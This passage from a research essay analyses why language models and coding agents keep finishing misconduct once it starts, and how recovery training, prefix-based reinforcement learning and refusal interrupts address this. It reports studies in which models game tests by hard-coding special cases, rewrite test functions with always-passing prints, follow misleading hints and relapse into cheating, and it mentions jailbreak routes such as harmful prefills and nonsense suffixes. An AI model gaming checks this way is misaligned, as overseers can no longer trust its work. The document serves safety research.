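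In a small demonstration, a language model completed the phrase "This man is a" with two tokens, and a toxicity classifier scored the result. Because the completions were so short, the total probability of an offensive one could be calculated exactly. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered this probability quickly at first and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept lowering it, with almost the same average reward.

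The method also gave a better trade-off between average reward and bad outputs for models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters. Each of its training steps takes about twice as much compute, so it was given half as many updates in the comparison. When a weaker KL term left the models more room to improve, the methods with more updates did better.

These experiments measured the total probability of bad outputs, not continuation after a prefix, but the effect on continuation can be estimated with the two-step model. If the search always finds finished special cases, the extra step lowers the onset log-odds in proportion to 1 − p and the continuation log-odds in proportion to 1 − q, where p and q are again the probabilities of starting and finishing. The ratio between the two reductions is the same as under an ordinary penalty, so continuation is still about 92% when onset has fallen from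 50% to 0.1%.

RePULSe lowers continuation faster than an ordinary penalty does because its update doesn't shrink as starts become rare. Bringing continuation down from 95% to 50% takes less than three times as long as bringing onset down to 0.1%, whereas under an ordinary penalty it takes hundreds of thousands of times as long. RePULSe could therefore lower continuation eventually, but only after making onset extremely rare, while training that starts from a prefix lowers continuation directly.

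The search may also work poorly when the main model almost never writes a bad output, because the second model then has few examples to learn from.

### Interrupting the model without retraining it

Any-Depth Alignment (Zhang et al., ICLR 2026) does not change the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues found that a model often refuses if the marker that opens an assistant's turn is inserted in the middle of a harmful answer. At intervals, such as every 100 tokens, their software copies the output so far, adds the marker and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the user receives the refusal and the answer ends. Otherwise, the software discards the copy and the original answer continues.

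For most models with strong safety training, this produced refusals more than 95% of the time at every depth tested. It worked less well for a DeepSeek model that was less likely to refuse. A second version uses the linear classifier described earlier instead of the extra text. It stopped nearly all harmful answers after openings of up to 2,500 tokens, including the DeepSeek model's, and flagged almost no harmless ones.

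Activations for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped at the very start of an answer but separated as it went on. The classifier is therefore more reliable when it checks later, though by then the model has written more harmful text.

The weights don't change, so the continuation probability doesn't either, and anyone who runs an open-weight model without the extra software gets the original behaviour. A coding agent might also reconsider a half-written special case after the marker, but it has no standard refusal for the software to detect, so the developer would have to define what counts as abandoning the special case.

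### What recovery training costs

Adding harmful openings to refusal training doesn't seem to increase the risk that a model will refuse harmless requests. On XSTest, the benchmark for unnecessary refusals, Zhang and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 14.0% for the original Gemma-2-9b and 12.8% for the version with recovery training. In a test by Xie and colleagues, Llama-3 refused 39.5% of harmless prompts after plain refusal training and 20.0% after training with harmful openings.

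Their capability scores followed a similar pattern. Llama-3's accuracy on grade-school maths problems was 75.4% originally, 70.5% after plain refusal training and 72.1% after training with harmful openings. The loss seems to come from fine-tuning in general, since the harmful openings didn't add to it.

These tests measure whether a model refuses a harmless request, but they don't cover a model that abandons legitimate work halfway. The line `if x == 7:` is reasonable in a function that is supposed to treat 7 differently. A developer who trained an agent to back out after such lines would also need examples where the agent should finish.

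In the training examples from Qi and colleagues, the refusal interrupts the harmful opening mid-sentence with no transition, and they acknowledge that the result isn't coherent language. People rarely write such text, which is one reason it was missing from earlier training. An abrupt refusal is good enough for a chat model, but an agent that stops in the middle of a line leaves broken code, so its examples should show it removing the special case and telling the user. Young adds that refusing partway can be worse than finishing and giving context.

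Recovery training protects less against attacks that don't supply the start of an answer. On harmful requests posed as code, Llama-3's unsafe rate was 58.8% after plain refusal training and 46.7% when the training also included harmful openings. Mistral's rate rose from 77.5% to 92.5% with the same addition. Qi and colleagues found that appending optimised nonsense text to a request still worked 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%. Their model also remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful answers.

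### Which part of the training does the work

These models' strong tendency to continue the behaviour once it has started can be changed. Training on a few hundred examples that began partway through the behaviour lowered it substantially, but training on plain refusals to the same requests didn't.

Xie and colleagues have further evidence that training mainly corrects behaviour in the states it includes. Their full method, DeepRefusal, also removes a direction in the model's activations at random during training. This direction is closely associated with refusing, so the model has to learn to refuse without it. They tested Llama-3 both with a harmful prefix and with that direction removed.

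| Training | Unsafe after a harmful prefix | Unsafe with the refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful openings only | 3.0% | 77.7% |
| Removed direction only | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| Both | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Training a model to refuse under one kind of disruption gave almost no protection against the other. A model that has learned to refuse even with part of its refusal mechanism disabled will still continue a harmful answer if it has never been trained to stop partway through one.

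These results show that continuation falls when training covers it. In the two-step model, a penalty lowers the continuation log-odds in proportion to q(1 − q), where q is the probability of continuing, even when the prefix is supplied. Imitating a recovery lowers them in proportion to q, as unlikelihood training does, so when q is 99.9% the update is 1,000 times as large as the penalty's. Recovery examples therefore overcome saturation as well as poor coverage, and their success doesn't show which of the two had kept continuation high.

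RECAP is better evidence for coverage, because it kept the policy gradient and changed where the samples began. But its models continued only about half of the unsafe prefixes before training, so saturation was probably mild on many requests. We can't infer from its success how well a penalty after supplied prefixes would work on a model that continues 99.9% of the time.

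## Finding out why continuation stayed high, and when it matters

Suppose a team finds that its penalised coding agent starts a special case in only 0.1% of outputs but finishes 92% of those it starts. The agent may have been so likely to finish that training hardly changed that probability (saturation). The scoring rule may have applied the whole penalty at the start. Or the agent may have made too few starts to learn from (coverage). Each cause calls for a different change to the training. For example, starting samples from prefixes in which a special case has already begun gives the agent more starts to learn from, but it won't help if stopping doesn't improve the score.

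### Scoring a group of continuations

1. Collect about 100 prefixes from different tasks, all cut at the same stage of the behaviour.
2. Have the checkpoint from before the penalty write 16 continuations of each, at the temperature used in training.
3. Score every complete output with the program that computed the reward in training, including the monitor.
4. Have a separate judge mark whether each continuation finishes the behaviour or stops.
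5. For each prefix, compare the average score of the continuations that stop with the average score of those that finish.
6. Repeat with the penalised checkpoint and any checkpoints saved in between.

The old checkpoint shows what training had to work with at the beginning, and the penalised one shows what further training would have.

| Result | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all continuations finish | Saturation | Add examples of recovery |
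| Some stop but score no better | Penalty already incurred | Change the scoring rule |
| Some stop and score better | Poor coverage | Start some training samples from prefixes |

A single group in which all 16 continuations finish is weak evidence of saturation. This would happen 44% of the time if the agent finishes with probability 0.95, and 85% of the time if it finishes with probability 0.99. With 100 prefixes, the team would expect about 44 such groups in the first case and 85 in the second, which makes the two cases easy to tell apart.

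Counting these groups also shows whether prefixes differ in how often their continuations finish. Suppose 80% of all continuations finish. If every prefix has that rate, all continuations will finish in only about 3 groups in 100. If three quarters of the prefixes have a rate of 99.9% and the rest have a rate of 20%, that number rises to about 74, although the average is still about 80%. Saturation would then explain why continuation stayed high for most prefixes, even though the average looks moderate.

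When stopping scores no better than continuing, the prefix may already have triggered the penalty, or the agent may be unable to solve the task honestly, so that failing the tests scores as low as cheating. The team can check which by completing a few prefixes with a known correct solution and scoring the results. If a correct ending is still penalised, the prefix has already triggered the penalty. If it earns full reward, the agent needs easier tasks or some credit for stopping honestly.

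When stopping does score better, the training logs show how often the agent had a chance to learn this. If the behaviour starts in 0.1% of outputs, 10,000 outputs contain about ten starts, and with a continuation probability of 92%, the agent stops in only about one of those ten. A short training run with the same reward, starting from partial outputs in which the behaviour has already begun, can test whether this was the problem. If continuation falls quickly, the main obstacle was that the agent had seen too few examples of stopping after a start.

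### Why GRPO learns nothing from equal rewards

When all the rewards in a group are equal, each one equals the group average, so the numerator of GRPO's advantage is zero. The standard deviation in the denominator is also zero, but *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds a small constant to prevent division by zero, so every advantage is zero. Because the advantages multiply the gradients, the group adds nothing to the policy gradient, whether all its answers succeeded or all failed. If the objective includes a KL term, only that term still acts on the group, as *ExTra* (2026) points out. It pulls the model towards the reference model, which usually still has the behaviour.

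With two possible rewards and independent samples, the chance that a group of G answers has equal rewards is

q^G + (1 − q)^G

where q is the probability of the penalised result. The percentages for 16 continuations above come from this formula, because the second term is negligible when q is high. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes training in which 85% of groups carried no gradient at the worst point.

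Ordinary loss and accuracy curves don't reveal the problem. He, Sun and colleagues found it in 28–45% of training batches on mathematics. They propose tracking the share of equal-reward groups, which requires only the rewards that training already computes. Across 245 training configurations, this share early in training explained 62% of the variance in final accuracy. A team that trains from prefixes could track the share separately for groups that start from a prefix.

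Equal rewards also affect the rare starts in ordinary training. At an onset rate of 0.1%, the ten starts in 10,000 outputs will nearly always fall in different groups of 16. If the agent abandons the special case and solves the task, it gets the same reward as the other fifteen samples when they are honest solutions, so GRPO doesn't reinforce the recovery. If it finishes the special case, it gets an advantage of about −3.9, but saturation still weakens the effect on continuation. When all 16 samples continue from the same prefix, GRPO compares stopping with finishing, and if only one sample recovers successfully, it gets an advantage of about +3.9.

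That comparison works only if the model recovers in at least one answer. Peng and colleagues discard prompts on which every answer fails, so their training would exclude any prefix that the model always continues.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar problem with a model that rarely admitted it didn't know an answer. The developers first fine-tuned it on examples in which two thirds of the answers were such admissions. They then sampled 16 answers to each candidate question and used the question for reinforcement learning only if those answers received different rewards. The same order would suit a saturated behaviour, with fine-tuning on recovery examples first and reinforcement learning from prefixes afterwards.

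*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly training can go without enough variation. The researchers taught models to follow misleading hints on multiple-choice questions, then tried to remove the habit. They measured cheating by how often a model switched to the hinted wrong option on questions it answered correctly without a hint.

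For Qwen3-4B, this rate was 71.9% before GRPO and 74.8% afterwards, and accuracy without hints fell from 46.8% to 25.1%. One round of fine-tuning on correct answers before GRPO cut the cheating rate to 1.3%, which the researchers attribute to more varied samples. They also tested PEARL, a version of GRPO that adds groups of samples that continue from random points in stored cheating answers. PEARL cut the cheating rate to 1.6% without the initial fine-tuning and kept accuracy at 49.7%.

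### Mixed causes and faulty scores

The causes can combine. In the two-step model, saturation let onset fall first, and continuation then stayed high because there were too few starts. The old checkpoint would produce many groups in which every continuation finishes, and the later training logs would contain hardly any starts.

The cause can also change within an output. The agent may often stop after the comment that announces a special case, but gain nothing because the monitor has already flagged the comment. It may almost never stop after `return`. The team should therefore test prefixes cut at several points. If stopping doesn't raise the score, the team should change the scoring rule first, because reinforcement learning from prefixes can't favour recovery until recovery scores better than continuing.

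If the judge mislabels finishing as stopping, saturation can look like a penalty already incurred. Suppose the agent always finishes and the judge wrongly marks 5% of continuations as stops. About 56% of groups of 16 will then appear to contain a stop, and these false stops will score no better than the other continuations because they are also finished special cases.

The detector that sets the reward can cause other errors. If it reacts to any mention of a special case, it will penalise an agent that stops and explains the faulty test. If it misses some finished special cases, the gap between stopping and finishing will look too small, and training will favour whatever wording it misses. People should read a sample of continuations from each combination of verdict and score.

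Judges can disagree a lot about the same answers. In a second experiment, He, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, and then trained it on safe answers. Three outside judges estimated that 3.8%, 8.3% and 12.1% of its answers were still harmful. All three gave PEARL a much lower rate, so the ranking was more reliable than the percentages.

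If a model recovers only because it is reacting to a prefix it didn't write, the team could also blame coverage when the real cause was saturation. In their study of prefill awareness, Wang and colleagues argue that a misaligned model could pass continuation tests this way only if it reliably objected to supplied misconduct and never objected to its own. But an occasional reaction to supplied text is enough to distort a diagnosis based on a few stops per group.

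### How many completed cases are at stake

At an onset of 0.1%, an agent with a continuation probability of 92% completes 920 special cases per million tasks. Lowering continuation to 10% would reduce that to 100. If later training or unfamiliar inputs raised onset to 1%, the totals would be 9,200 and 1,000. At an onset of 10%, they would be 92,000 and 10,000. These figures assume continuation stays the same, although training that brings the behaviour back could raise continuation too.

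An agent can also continue a special case it didn't start. If one task in 1,000 arrives with a special case half-written by a colleague or another agent, the agent would complete about 920 of these per million tasks at the higher continuation rate and 100 at the lower one. Making the agent less likely to start its own special cases wouldn't prevent any of these.

### Do quiet checkpoints relapse?

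Some evidence suggests that models that rarely misbehave can still differ greatly in what they will do after more training. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems whose tests had three known loopholes. At each checkpoint, they showed the model the same cheating solutions and asked whether each solved the task, whether the tests would accept it and why. They scored each checkpoint by how often its replies showed a strong grasp of all three.

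Among checkpoints that were cheating less than 5% of the time, those with low scores cheated about 5% of the time twenty training steps later, while those with high scores cheated 37% of the time.

In another run, they took a checkpoint that cheated 40% of the time and rewarded it using a complete set of tests. Cheating fell to 3%, but the score stayed at about 0.73. When they restored the faulty tests, cheating was back above 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run. The remaining 3% may explain part of this speed, because some cheats could be rewarded immediately. The score also measures whether the model understands a cheat, which isn't the same as whether it would continue one.

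EleutherAI came closer to testing continuation itself. Four kinds of exploit never appeared in ordinary samples from the first three checkpoints it examined, but the model used them often later. Estimates based on forced prefixes were already higher at the second and third checkpoints than at the first, although, as noted earlier, predicting later exploits from them was an easy task.

Misconduct can also fade and return within one reinforcement learning run. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, let two small models rewrite the function that tested their code. The models tried this immediately, but their own solutions failed the new tests. By about step 10 they had mostly turned to solving the problems. From about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, this time using print statements that always passed.

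This happened with all five random seeds for both models. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept finding correct solutions and never relapsed, but Llama-3.2-3B still did. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, both models relapsed sooner. No penalty caused the quiet period, and cheating was still rewarded, so the result mainly shows that a low rate of cheating can be temporary when honest work earns little reward.

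He, Jiang and colleagues tested whether a behaviour returns after it has been deliberately suppressed. They trained GPT-OSS-20b to stop following misleading hints, then fine-tuned copies on either unrelated reasoning or more examples of this cheating. The table gives the cheating rates.

| Method of suppression | Before further training | After 6,000 unrelated examples | After 2,000 cheating examples |
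|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

PEARL kept the lowest cheating rate because it had started lower, but it didn't slow the relapse in this experiment. After the unrelated training, the log-odds of cheating rose by about 0.7 for all three methods. After the cheating examples, they rose by 2.6 for PEARL and by 2.1 to 2.2 for the others.

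Prefixes seem to have slowed the relapse in the experiment with insecure code. With 24 training samples per prompt for both methods, 18,000 more examples of insecure code raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.50% to 1.50% after GRPO but left it almost unchanged after PEARL, at 0.13% before and 0.12% after. These rates reflect few harmful answers, about 4 and then 12 in 800 for GRPO and one each time for PEARL. The researchers didn't measure continuation separately, so it is an inference that lower continuation slowed the relapse.

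Later training doesn't always bring a behaviour back. In the same experiment, training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples barely changed the rate in the model that had been through GRPO (from 0.25% to 0.38%) and lowered it in the one that had been through ordinary fine-tuning (from 3.6% to 0.9%).

Unfamiliar inputs can raise onset without any further training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied models trained on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless conversations. These models could behave well in standard tests but still misbehave when a prompt resembled the insecure code training, for example by asking for the answer as a Python string. A team that measures an onset of 0.1% on its own test prompts may therefore find a much higher onset on other prompts.

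### When low onset is enough

If onset stays near zero and the agent only continues its own text, a high continuation probability does little harm. An agent that starts a special case in one of every million tasks and finishes 92% of those it starts will complete about one per million tasks, so lowering continuation could prevent at most about one per million.

A developer could also lower onset further. Reducing it from 0.1% to about 0.011% would cut completed cases from 920 to 100 per million without changing continuation. In the two-step model, an ordinary penalty would take about eight times as long to do this as to lower onset from 50% to 0.1%, but there might be a quicker way, such as removing the faulty tests that prompt the behaviour.

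Recovery training has drawbacks too. Someone has to collect suitable prefixes, and the extra groups need computation. In the PEARL runs with 24 samples per prompt, 16 came from prefixes. The RECAP experiments showed that using prefixes on every harmful request can make a model worse at starting safely. An agent might also learn to abandon legitimate work. And prefixes don't always give the most lasting result. On Qwen3-4B, ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers withstood 2,000 new cheating examples better than PEARL did.

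But moderate use needn't make a model less helpful. Peng and colleagues found that DSLlama-8B gave helpful answers to 91.9% of the harmless requests in XSTest after RECAP, compared with 78.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning. RECAP also trained the model to recover from unnecessary refusals, which probably accounts for much of the gain. DSQwen-14B scored 96.8% after either kind of training.

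The case for lowering continuation is strongest when a developer releases a model's weights, because other people can then fine-tune the model and supply any prefix. It is also strong for agents that take over unfinished work, and for misconduct where a single completed case could do serious damage. For a hosted model that rejects prefills and starts each task from scratch, the developer might reasonably focus on monitoring and lowering onset instead. Even then, repeating the continuation test after each later round of training would take little compute, since 100 prefixes with 16 samples each require only 1,600 continuations.
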